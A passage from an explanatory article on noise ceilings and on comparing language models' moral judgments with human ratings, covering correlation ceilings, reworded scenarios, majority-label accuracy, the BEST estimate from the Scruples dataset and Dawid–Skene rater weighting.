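| Average of four | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Model | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The model scored higher than a single rater in every condition, and higher than four raters together in one condition. Kolling and colleagues expressed its performance as an equivalent number of raters by solving √(ρₘ × ρₙ) = r for m. The model matched 2.6 raters for words alone, and 5.1 and 4.1 raters for words in sentences. But it reached at most about four fifths of the ceiling. The older word ratings, which came from different people, reached 84% of the ceiling for words alone, compared with 80% for the model.

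A rater who scores lower than the model has not necessarily judged badly. Rater D in the previous section's example gave a personal view of eating meat rather than a guess at the average. A fair test would ask people to predict what others will say and compare those predictions with the model's.

### Scores above the ceiling

The noise ceiling is an expected value, and a model can exceed an estimate of it by luck. Sampling errors in a particular set of items may favour the model, and the estimated ceiling may itself be too low. Kolling and colleagues collected their ratings in two rounds, and the mean ratings of the two rounds correlated at 0.66 to 0.81. After they corrected for the noise in both rounds, the correlations were 1.02 or 1.03, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. They attribute the excess to estimation noise. As far as anyone can tell, a model that scores 2% or 3% above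 an estimated ceiling has also only matched it.

Training on the test ratings can push a model's correlation much further above the ceiling. A model that has seen the mean ratings in the test can reproduce their sampling errors along with the population means, so its correlation can approach 1 however small the panel was. This can happen unintentionally, because language models learn from web text and many rating datasets are freely available online. A score well above the ceiling is a reason to check whether the training data included the test ratings. The survey model that correlated at 0.47 is less likely to have seen the test answers, because its training data came from 2024 and the answers from 2026.

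Keeping the test items out of the training data does not fully solve the problem if the raters are the same. Suppose a panel of three rates every item and two of its members are vegetarians. A model trained on some of their ratings could learn that this panel judges anything involving meat harshly, and so predict its verdicts on new items better than the population mean would. With the variance breakdown above (30% items, 30% severity, 20% personal views and 20% inconsistency), the ceiling for a model that predicts the population mean was 0.83. For a model that predicts the panel's own steady views, the ceiling is 0.92, because only inconsistency counts as noise.

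Maier and colleagues try to predict the steady responses of the people actually tested, so they find that the usual estimators are too low when those people differ. The gap shrinks as the number of people grows. The usual estimators are right for a researcher who wants to know about the population, and in that case the part of the score above 0.83 reflects knowledge of three particular people.

The opposite error arises when all the raters lean the same way. If a panel is all students, any opinion that students share but other people do not will appear in both halves of every split, so all the estimators will count it as signal. The resulting ceiling is correct for predicting what students think, but too high for predicting the wider public's average from the students' ratings.

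## Why correlations with average verdicts can be so high

People disagree about morality, yet language models can match their average verdicts very closely. *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (Dillion and three colleagues, 2023) compared people's moral ratings of 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies with those of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and found a correlation of 0.95. The acts ranged in severity from yelling at a server to harming another person. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) summarises this result, then disputes what it means.

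### The 2026 study

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, tested four models on 144 scenarios. Half were originals from the 2023 set. The other half were new versions that differed in meaning as well as wording, with changes to how much an act helped or harmed, how vulnerable the person affected was, or how intentional the act was. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, rated scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Each model rated the same scenarios on the same scale.

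Over all 144 scenarios, correlations with the mean human ratings ran from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. The table also gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between a model's rating and the human mean.

| Model | Correlation, original | Correlation, new | Squared error, original | Squared error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 2.29 |
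| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The new scenarios help to rule out memorisation. The originals come from published papers and may have been in the models' training data, but the new ones are unlikely to have been. Across the four models, the average error on a new scenario was only 0.08 points larger than on the matching original, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.20. Memorisation therefore explains little of the agreement, except perhaps for GPT-3.5, whose squared error rose by almost half on the new scenarios.

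Dillion and colleagues also measured how precise the human means were. They randomly split the raters into two halves 1,000 times and compared the halves' means for each scenario. These differed by 0.23 points on average. Since individual ratings of a scenario had a standard deviation of about 1.35 points, this difference implies roughly 90 raters per scenario.

### Averaging and the choice of items

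Averaging the verdicts of 90 raters removes most of their disagreement from the scores the model is compared with. The remaining noise lowers the correlation less when the items' average verdicts are further apart.

Ratings of the same item in the new scenarios have an average standard deviation of 1.37 points. If ten people rate each item, the sampling error of the mean rating has a variance of 1.37²/10, or 0.188. If the items range from rescues to assaults, their population means might have a variance of 6. The reliability of the mean rating would then be 6/6.188, or 0.97, and the noise ceiling, which is the square root of the reliability, would be 0.98.

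Now suppose the researcher drops the clear cases and keeps only contested items, whose population means have a variance of 0.5. The raters disagree about each item just as much as before, but the reliability falls to 0.5/0.688, or 0.73, and the ceiling falls to 0.85.

| Raters per item | Ceiling, item variance 6 | Ceiling, item variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
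| 90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

A perfect predictor would have a correlation of 0.87 with even one person's ratings if the items were widely spread, but with contested items it would reach that level only against the average of about a dozen raters per item.

A model's own errors also lower the correlation more when the items span a narrow range. Suppose a model's scores miss the population means by about 0.6 points, and its errors are unrelated to the items. With ten raters per item, its scores would correlate with the mean ratings at 0.96 on the widely spread items and at 0.65 on the contested ones. The lower ceiling explains only part of this drop. The rest arises because an error of 0.6 points is small compared with the difference in mean ratings between a rescue and an assault, but large compared with the difference between two disputed acts.

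The scenarios in this line of research are mostly clear cases. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the scenarios from the 2023 study, put them in a uniform format, collected new ratings on the same scale from −4 to 4, and published the mean rating for each scenario. Sixteen of the means lie between 2.40 and 3.40, and the other fourteen lie between −3.49 and −1.96, so none is near the middle of the scale. The variance of the means is 8.6, even higher than in the example.

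On these 30 items, the four models tested correlated with the human means at 0.97 to 0.99. A far simpler predictor that gave one score to all sixteen acts that people approve of and another to all fourteen that they condemn would also correlate with the published means at 0.99.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings show how much the difference between good and bad acts raises the correlation. Its ratings correlate with the human means at 0.99 over all 30 items, but at −0.09 among the sixteen good acts and 0.56 among the fourteen bad acts. The correlations within each group are rough because the groups are small, but noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the drop. About 187 people rated each item, which is enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.95 within either group. For example, people reliably rated housing five nieces and nephews for a year (3.40) above turning down a well-paid job with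 a weapons manufacturer (2.40), while GPT-4o-mini gave the two acts almost the same score (3.89 and 3.86).

A correlation of 0.95 or more on such items is good evidence that a model can tell acts that most people approve of from acts that most people condemn, which early language models could not do reliably. It is weak evidence about finer distinctions or about questions on which people are divided. This limits a good deal of research, since curated items are common. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and criticise existing evaluations for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully curated scenarios.

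### High correlation with the wrong ratings

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues raised a different objection in *ChatGPT Does Not Replicate Human Moral Judgments* (Scientific Reports, 2025), that a model's ratings can rise and fall with people's and still be wrong about how good or bad each act seems to them. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the researchers compared ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from the human average on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

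Correlation cannot detect this kind of exaggeration, because it ignores the scale of the scores. The same pattern appears in the 30 original items of Schröder and colleagues, where GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlate at 0.99 with the human means but are more extreme on 29 items, with an average gap of 0.89 points across all 30. In the 2026 study, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B both correlated at 0.95 with people on the new scenarios, but GPT-5's squared error was 1.10 and Qwen's was 0.61.

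Grizzard and colleagues also found that one model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This is weaker evidence than the gaps, because some of the clumping may come from comparing single answers with averages. An average over many people can take almost any value, but one person answering in whole numbers on a nine-point scale can use at most nine. The clumping still matters when a model gives the same score to acts that people clearly distinguish.

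The objection is more serious for some uses of the ratings than for others. Researchers who only need to rank scenarios by severity, for example to choose materials for an experiment, can use exaggerated scores. If the exaggeration is consistent, they can also estimate it from a small set of human ratings and rescale the model's answers. Researchers who replace human participants altogether have no such ratings, and would report that people condemn an act more strongly than they do.

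Dillion and colleagues offer a partial reply. GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3-32B showed no significant tendency to rate scenarios higher or lower than people did, which the researchers suggest may be an improvement over older models. The absolute gaps between the models' ratings and the human means were significantly greater than zero, but so were the gaps between the two halves of the human sample in all 1,000 splits. They therefore argue that a significant gap is not in itself evidence of a misalignment that matters in practice.

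That last point is correct, and it applies to the figure of 52 out of 60. With enough raters, even a trivial difference becomes statistically clear, so we can infer little about the size of the gaps from how many are clear. The comparison with split halves is a rather weak test, though. Absolute gaps can't be negative, so their average will almost always be above zero, for halves and models alike.

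The sizes of the gaps are more informative, and they support the critics. An average difference of 0.23 points between halves corresponds to a mean squared difference of about 0.08. Over all 144 scenarios, the models' mean squared errors were 7 to 23 times as large: 0.57 for Qwen-3-32B, 1.00 for GPT-5, 1.37 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.92 for GPT-3.5. Sampling error in the full set of human ratings should contribute only about 0.02 to each of these figures, so nearly all of the error comes from the models.

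The lack of a directional tendency does not rule out overly extreme ratings either, because if a model rates good acts too high and bad acts too low, the errors cancel in the average. On the 30 original items of Schröder and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's ratings average only 0.15 points lower than people's, although the typical gap is 0.89 points.

Even if the scenarios overlap, the reply also concerns different models from those Grizzard and colleagues tested, so it cannot show that the gaps they found were small. To test that, someone would have to split their 940 raters in the same way and compare the difference between the halves with the models' errors on the 60 situations.

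### Scenarios reworded to change their meaning

Schröder and colleagues suspected that models match people on familiar scenarios because they respond to familiar strings of words. To test this, they wrote a second version of each of their 30 items that kept most of the words but changed the meaning, sometimes by altering a single letter. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to ..." became "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded items. They warned raters that some behaviours might seem bizarre but were not errors, and told them to assume the behaviour had happened.

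The models received the same instructions, along with a few example ratings. They were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70b and Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
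| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70b | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People changed their ratings far more than the models did when the items were reworded. The average human verdict changed sign on eight of the 30 items, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. Its ratings of the reworded items predicted people's ratings of those items hardly better than its ratings of the original items did (0.53 versus 0.52). Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning, and that psychologists should not use them as participants.

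Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the reworded items were poor tests because people could not make sense of them either. Their examples include "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten" and an item about a lift, reworded so that the neighbour left outside is "an elderly mosquito". They had people rate how confusing the items were and compared the ratings with those for their own scenarios.

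| Items | Average confusion | Average standard deviation of moral ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues, original | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| Schröder and colleagues, reworded | 2.70 | 1.66 |
| Dillion and colleagues, original | 1.44 | 1.32 |
| Dillion and colleagues, new | 1.58 | 1.37 |

The reworded items were clearly the most confusing and the most divisive, but the difference is smaller than the mosquito example suggests. The researchers asked models to predict people's confusion on a scale from 1 (perfectly clear) to 7 (extremely confusing). If people used the same scale, an average of 2.70 is much closer to clear than to confusing.

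Across all the items, models made larger errors where people were more confused and where they disagreed more. Confusion, disagreement and which model was used together explained 30% of the variation in the size of the errors. The models' average error was larger on the reworded items than on the originals, and Dillion and colleagues then asked how far confusion and disagreement could explain this gap. They estimated the size of the gap in three ways.

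| Adjustment | Gap in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.69 to 1.47 |
| For confusion | 0.63 | 0.06 to 1.20 |
| For confusion and disagreement | 0.44 | −0.21 to 1.08 |

After both adjustments the gap is no longer statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that unstable human judgments were probably responsible for much of the poor performance. But the best estimate of the remaining gap is 0.44 points, two fifths of the original. The interval runs from a small advantage on the reworded items to a gap as large as the unadjusted one, and thirty pairs are too few to distinguish between these possibilities. The comparison for the researchers' own 72 pairs was also non-significant, but its interval ended at 0.20, which rules out a large gap.

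Imprecise human means, one possible meaning of "unstable", can explain very little here. A panel that disagrees gives a noisier average, but if each reworded item had about 90 raters, as the researchers' own scenarios seem to have had, a standard deviation of 1.66 would put the mean off by about 0.14 points on average. Sampling error could then account for at most 0.14 of the 1.08 points. People disagreed even more in the data of Schröder and colleagues, where the reworded items had an average standard deviation of 2.23. But about 187 people rated each item, so the noise ceiling was still about 0.99, far above the 0.46 to 0.64 that the models reached.

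The choice of items explains somewhat more of the high correlations. Rewording the items pulled the human means towards the middle of the scale and reduced their variance from 8.6 to 1.7. If the models' prediction errors had stayed the same size, this narrower spread alone would have lowered their correlations from 0.97–0.99 to 0.83–0.95. The actual correlations were much lower.

A more plausible version of the argument is that raters imagined different situations. Someone who pictures a kitten clawing at a sapling and someone who assumes a misprint are judging different acts. The average of their ratings may be precise, but it doesn't describe anybody's view of a particular act, so failing to predict it doesn't necessarily mean a model is bad at moral judgment. This is a good reason to leave such items out of a test.

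It is a weaker reason to adjust for disagreement across all the items, because disagreement is also a sign that a question is hard. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller gap fits their explanation but does not rule out that models do worse on harder items, and they call the models' difficulty with divisive scenarios an important limitation.

Adjusting for disagreement would also shrink the gap if the model's only fault was to overlook how the new wording changed an item's meaning. On a scale from −4 to 4, a mean close to either end requires most people to agree, while a mean near zero leaves room for them to disagree. A model that simply repeats its verdict on the original item, as GPT-4o-mini nearly did, will make large errors wherever the new wording has moved the human mean to the middle, and those items tend to have the most disagreement. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded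 items were 3.5 points from zero on average, compared with 1.1 for the human means.

Some of the reworded items are perfectly clear, and GPT-4o-mini failed on several of them.

| Reworded item | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill *rats* in the neighbourhood | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| *Running on* the marathon course in order to win | 1.22 | −3.90 |

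In the originals, the prisoners were wrongfully convicted, the traps were for stray cats and the runner took a shortcut. None of the new versions is absurd. People disagreed more about the prisoners than about any of the other 59 items (the standard deviation was 2.93), but on average they disapproved of the campaign. The model rated it about as highly as the original. Confusing items may have exaggerated the failure that Schröder and colleagues reported, but they did not cause it.

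It is less certain that the failure extends to better models. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and Llama and Centaur responded more to the changes. Dillion and colleagues included GPT-5 in their analysis, but the gap of 1.08 points is an average over four models, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 did on its own. The results on their new scenarios are encouraging, since all four models handled coherent changes of meaning well. The difficulty of that test depends on how often the changes reversed people's verdicts, because overlooking a change does little to lower a model's score when the verdict stays the same.

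A better test would use many items that people find clear and judge the opposite way after the rewording, as with the rats and the marathon. Models could help select these items. GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's own ratings, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 for GPT-3.5. Researchers could use such predictions to discard confusing scenarios, such as the elderly mosquitoes, before paying anyone to rate them.

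## Majority labels and the best possible classifier

Many moral datasets contain verdicts instead of ratings. Each rater picks a category, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", and the researchers keep only the majority label. They then report a model's accuracy, the share of items on which its verdict matches that label. A small panel's majority can differ from the population's, so accuracy has a ceiling too.

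### How often a perfect predictor matches the panel

Suppose 60% of a population would call an act wrong, and a researcher asks three people at random. The probability that most of the three say "wrong" is 0.648, the sum of the probabilities that all three do (0.6³ = 0.216) and that exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). A predictor that always gives the population's majority answer therefore matches the panel's majority label on only 64.8% of such items, and the other 35.2% count as errors. When the population splits 90 to 10, it matches 97.2% of the time.

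| Raters per item | 60–40 split | 75–25 split | 90–10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 89.6% | 99.1% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 96.6% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Adding raters improves majority labels much less than it improves mean ratings. In the earlier example with a single-rating reliability of 0.30, ten raters gave a ceiling of 0.90. On a 60–40 item, the majority of eleven raters still picks the wrong side a quarter of the time. One rater's change of mind can reverse the majority label on a close item but shifts a mean rating only slightly.

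The ceiling for a dataset is the average of the ceilings for its items. If people split 60–40 on half the items and 90–10 on the other half, a perfect predictor matches the majority labels of three-person panels 81% of the time. The ceiling therefore depends mainly on how many items with close splits the dataset contains.

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data (*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, 2025). For predicting one random person's verdict on an item that splits people 60–40, it is 40%. Agreement between people understates what a model could reach. Two random people agree on such an item 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while the best possible classifier, which always gives the majority verdict, agrees with a random person 60% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022)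 made the same point with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement also depends on how common each verdict is. If 90% of labels are "not wrong", two people who hand out labels at random in those proportions will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Chance-corrected agreement, of which Cohen's kappa is the best-known version, subtracts this:

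κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people actually agree on 90% of the items, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If the two verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.80. When one verdict dominates, chance agreement is already high, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. The PABAK figures for the moral foundations corpora don't have this problem because PABAK fixes chance agreement at 50%.

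In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts for each of 14 political science concepts. Pairs of raters agreed on 87% of the texts about climate security but only 72% of those about gun control. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was nearly the same for both, at 0.43 and 0.41, because fewer than 14% of the climate labels were positive. With 100 texts and so few positives, one changed label can change alpha substantially.

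### Scruples and the BEST score

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) provided the first ceiling for moral classification. Its dataset contains 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Readers vote in the comments, and the dataset includes 626,714 of these votes, with a median of eight per anecdote. In a sample of the anecdotes, 54.4% of votes blamed the other person, 29.8% the author, 4.8% everybody and 8.9% nobody, while 2.1% asked for more information. The dataset also has 10,000 pairs of short actions, such as putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. For each pair, five crowd workers each chose the less ethical action.

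Lourie and colleagues defined the best possible score as the score of an imaginary oracle that knows every item's response distribution in the population, but not which people will vote. The oracle gives the most common verdict when asked for a single one, and the response distribution when asked for probabilities. Nobody knows these distributions, so the researchers estimated the oracle's score from the votes and called the estimate BEST.

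The method starts by asking how divided items usually are. It describes this with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of curves for how the shares of several verdicts vary from item to item. The curve has one parameter α per verdict. Small values mean that most items are nearly unanimous, and large values mean that most are divided. BEST chooses the values that make the observed vote counts most probable. If an item has N votes, of which Y went to a given verdict, the expected share of the population behind that verdict is

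(Y + α for that verdict) / (N + sum of all the α)

For example, suppose a dataset has two equally common verdicts and three raters per item. If 72% of the panels are unanimous, both parameters are 0.3, and a 3–0 vote implies that about 92% of the population agrees. If only 40% of the panels are unanimous, both parameters are 2, and the same vote implies only 71% agreement.

BEST then draws a plausible response distribution for each item, scores it against the actual votes as if it were the oracle's prediction, and averages the scores over thousands of draws. Lourie and colleagues tested BEST on simulated data, where they knew the oracle's true score. The table gives the error in BEST's estimate as a percentage of the true score.

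| Simulated data | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the anecdotes | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Three raters per item | 1.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Shares that follow a mixture of Dirichlet curves | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Macro F1 is the average of each verdict's F1 score, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Cross-entropy measures how little probability a model gave to the verdicts people chose, so lower is better. Even the oracle's cross-entropy is above zero wherever people disagree.

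The researchers compared BEST with the language models of the time. The model with the best cross-entropy was a version of RoBERTa (2019) that they trained on the data.

| | Anecdotes, macro F1 | Anecdotes, cross-entropy | Action pairs, macro F1 | Action pairs, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.302 | 1.030 | 0.783 | 0.566 |
| People | 0.490 | – | 0.804 | – |
| BEST | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.498 |

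On the anecdotes, always predicting the forum's overall vote shares, regardless of the story, would give a cross-entropy of about 1.13. RoBERTa closed only about a quarter of the gap between that score and BEST. On the action pairs, it closed about two thirds of the gap between even odds and BEST. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models had more trouble following complicated stories than making basic ethical judgments. Today's models are far better at following stories, and researchers can still compare them with BEST because it depends only on the votes.

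BEST assumes that people vote independently and that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdict. Both assumptions may be false for the forum. Readers can see other comments before they vote, although the reply form comes first on the page. If some readers copy the majority, the votes will be more unanimous than people's independent opinions, and BEST will be too high. Some anecdotes have thousands more votes than others, and an anecdote may attract votes because it is controversial.

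### What three votes cannot reveal

With three raters per item, BEST relies heavily on the assumed curve. For example, with two possible verdicts, every item in one dataset might split the population 80–20, while in another dataset 36% of items are unanimous and 64% split 50–50. Three-person panels would be unanimous on 52% of the items in both datasets, and if the two verdicts are equally common overall in each, the vote counts would have the same distribution. A perfect predictor would match the majority label 90% of the time in the first dataset but 68% in the second. BEST would estimate about 82% for both.

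Estimates from real data vary for the same reason. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 raters each. If each panel's vote shares are assumed to match the population's, so that a 3–0 vote means nobody would dissent, the lowest possible error in predicting a random rater's label is 25.8%. An estimator that allows for unseen dissent puts it at 39.1%. The classifier under test had an error of 38.8%, which leaves up to 13 percentage points of possible improvement under the first estimate and none under the second. Across several estimators, with and without a correction for careless labels, Inoshita's only consistent finding was that at least a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. The results for offensiveness and irony also depended strongly on the estimator.

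An estimate of the lowest possible error can be impossibly high. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* gives an example from image recognition in which the estimate was higher than the error of an existing model.

### An unsure model and a divided public

A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5 may have learned that half of all people would say "wrong", or that nearly everyone would give the same verdict, though it can't tell which one. Most classifiers end in a layer called a softmax, which produces only one probability per verdict, so the output is the same in both cases.

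Lourie and colleagues replaced the softmax with a layer that outputs the α parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and trained the model on the vote counts. Each parameter divided by their sum gives the expected share for that verdict, as a softmax would. A larger sum means a more precise estimate of how the population splits. Parameters of 50 and 50 represent a confident prediction of a nearly even split, so a three-person panel should be unanimous only about 26% of the time. Parameters of 0.1 and 0.1 give the same expected shares, but imply that 87% of panels would be unanimous for one verdict or the other.

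The new layer lowered RoBERTa's cross-entropy slightly, from 1.046 to 1.030 on the anecdotes and from 0.577 to 0.566 on the action pairs. The gain probably came from using all the votes, since an ordinary softmax trained on the vote shares did equally well in a direct comparison. Cross-entropy depends only on the expected shares, so it doesn't directly measure how well a model distinguishes between kinds of uncertainty.

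Vote counts also omit how sure each side is. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a thread from the same forum in which the majority blamed the thread's author, but only 39% of the majority's comments expressed certainty, compared with 90% of the minority's.

### Ranking models among human raters

Skorski and Landowska compared language models with people on the moral foundations corpora described earlier, using more than 250,000 judgments from nearly 700 raters. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick marked which moral concerns each text expressed. The researchers estimated the correct labels with a version of the Dawid–Skene model rather than taking the majority label. The model, a statistical method from 1979, estimates the raters' competence at the same time.

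The method assumes that a text either expresses a value, such as care, or does not. It also assumes that each rater has a fixed chance of noticing care when it is there and a fixed chance of reporting it when it is not. The method gives more weight to raters whose labels fit the current consensus, updates the consensus using those weights, and repeats both steps until the weights and the consensus are consistent.

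Suppose that 20% of texts express care, and that raters report care in 50% of the texts that express it and 10% of the texts that don't. Now suppose that one of three raters reports care in a text. The joint probability of these ratings and care being present is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the joint probability of these ratings and care being absent is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.065. The probability that the text expresses care is therefore 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.065) ≈ 28%, even though the majority says no.

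The language models typically ranked in the top quarter of raters by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of present concerns that a rater finds and the share of absent ones that the rater leaves unmarked. On tweets, people averaged 67% to 75% for the five concerns, while the models scored 76% to 90%. The main difference was that people missed 53% of the concerns that were present across the corpora, while the models missed 19%. The models did raise more false alarms (16% versus 10%).

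The models' rankings were uneven. DeepSeek and Llama were only at the 43rd percentile for fairness in Reddit comments, and at the 14th for whether a comment had any moral content. Six people rated the Reddit comments, so moving one place in the ranking changed a model's percentile by about 14 points.

The case that models recognise moral values better than most raters runs as follows:

1. Each text has a correct label for each moral concern.
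2. Raters report the correct label with errors, and their errors are independent of one another.
3. Patterns of agreement therefore reveal both the probable correct labels and each rater's error rates.
4. The models match the probable correct labels more often than about three quarters of raters do.
5. So the models recognise moral values in text better than most raters do.

Raters' judgments may not be independent when the raters share a political outlook or a way of reading. If most raters miss the same subtle cue, the method will count their omission as evidence that the cue is absent.

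The ranking is also partly circular. Skorski and Landowska treated each language model as another rater, so its labels helped determine the answers they used to grade it. Suppose a model that detects care in 80% of the texts that express it, and in 16% of those that don't, also labels the example above as care. The estimated probability that the text expresses care rises from 28% to 66%, so the model's label is now judged probably correct. The effect should be strongest in the news corpus, which has only about 1.3 human judgments per text. The models' percentiles for care were 97 or 98 there, compared with 63 to 75 on Twitter, where each text had almost four human judgments. In a separate check that partly answers this objection, an independent expert reviewed selected posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the models in most cases. Because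 the check covered only posts of that kind, it is better evidence that people miss moral content than that the overall ranking is correct.

### Whether there is a correct label

The premise that each text has a correct label is fairly easy to defend for a question such as "does this text mention fairness?" The researcher can define fairness in the instructions, and a rater who missed a reference to it may agree that it is there once someone points it out. Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a scale from observable content to judgments that depend on raters' own beliefs. Identifying moral concerns in a text belongs somewhere in the middle of that scale, and judging whether an act is wrong belongs at the end where labels depend on raters' beliefs.

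If researchers applied the Dawid–Skene method to that question, they would be treating people with minority moral views as inaccurate raters. Suppose two members of a panel of five condemn every item that involves eating meat, and the other three do not. The method would estimate that the two often label acts as wrong when they are not, and would give their verdicts less weight on theft and assault too. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that the method is designed to reduce disagreement to a single answer.

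Someone who believes that moral questions have correct answers might still accept the premise, but the method also depends on raters being right more often than not. Skorski and Landowska built a mild version of that assumption into their model. In a society where most people approved of slavery, the method would rate abolitionists as the least competent judges of whether slavery was wrong.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check whether it is reasonable to assume that each item has a single correct label. Raters judge whether one another's labels are valid. If most of the variation comes from items that confuse everybody, the assumption is reasonable. If it comes from particular raters, or from pairs who consistently accept or reject each other's labels, the raters probably have different standards.

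Chew and colleagues also compared two definitions of error: departing from the consensus and later rejecting one's own label. Four people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and two months later they reviewed the labels, including their own. On ambiguous items, the odds that a rater had departed from the consensus were about nine times as high as on other items, but the odds that raters later rejected their own label were about a third lower. Many departures from the consensus were therefore judgments that the raters would stand by. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the labels themselves to identify ambiguous items. The task concerned logic and language, but people would probably stand by their minority verdicts at least as firmly on moral questions.

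### Texts that divide people

Nakamura and colleagues compared people with models without assuming that either had the correct labels. The three researchers, all doctoral students, independently labelled texts for 14 concepts, including moral rhetoric, and 13 language models followed the same instructions. The researchers set one person's label aside, checked whether the other two people agreed, and measured how often the models matched the set-aside label. For the seven concepts on which people agreed most, the models matched it about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed and 66% when they disagreed. For the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

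Much of this fall would occur even with a perfect predictor. With three raters and two possible labels, when the other two raters disagree, the rater set aside must agree with one of them and so belongs to a 2–1 majority. The 66% is therefore the rate at which models matched the majority label of 2–1 panels. If 60% of the population would choose a label, a 2–1 panel favours that label exactly 60% of the time, and if 75% would choose it, 75% of the time. If a larger group of similar raters would split about two to one on the contested texts, the models were already matching the panel majority about as often as any predictor could.

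The models' disagreements with one another are better evidence that these texts are difficult. In the seven tasks where people agreed best, two randomly chosen models gave different labels 7.5% of the time when all three people agreed, and 25% of the time when they did not. Noise in the human labels cannot cause models to disagree with one another. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. When they rewrote one task's instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, Krippendorff's alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people, although two small, older models did worse.

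The idea of a correct label is easier to defend for questions about what a text says, because researchers can often make the answer definite by writing a clearer rule. They cannot do the same for "Is this act wrong?", because a rule that settled every disputed case would replace the raters' moral judgment with the researchers' own.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also match the majority label but give different reasons for it than people do. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues selected 500 short items from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral questions. Three people judged each item, and for three of the five types of question they also chose reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority labels on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items.

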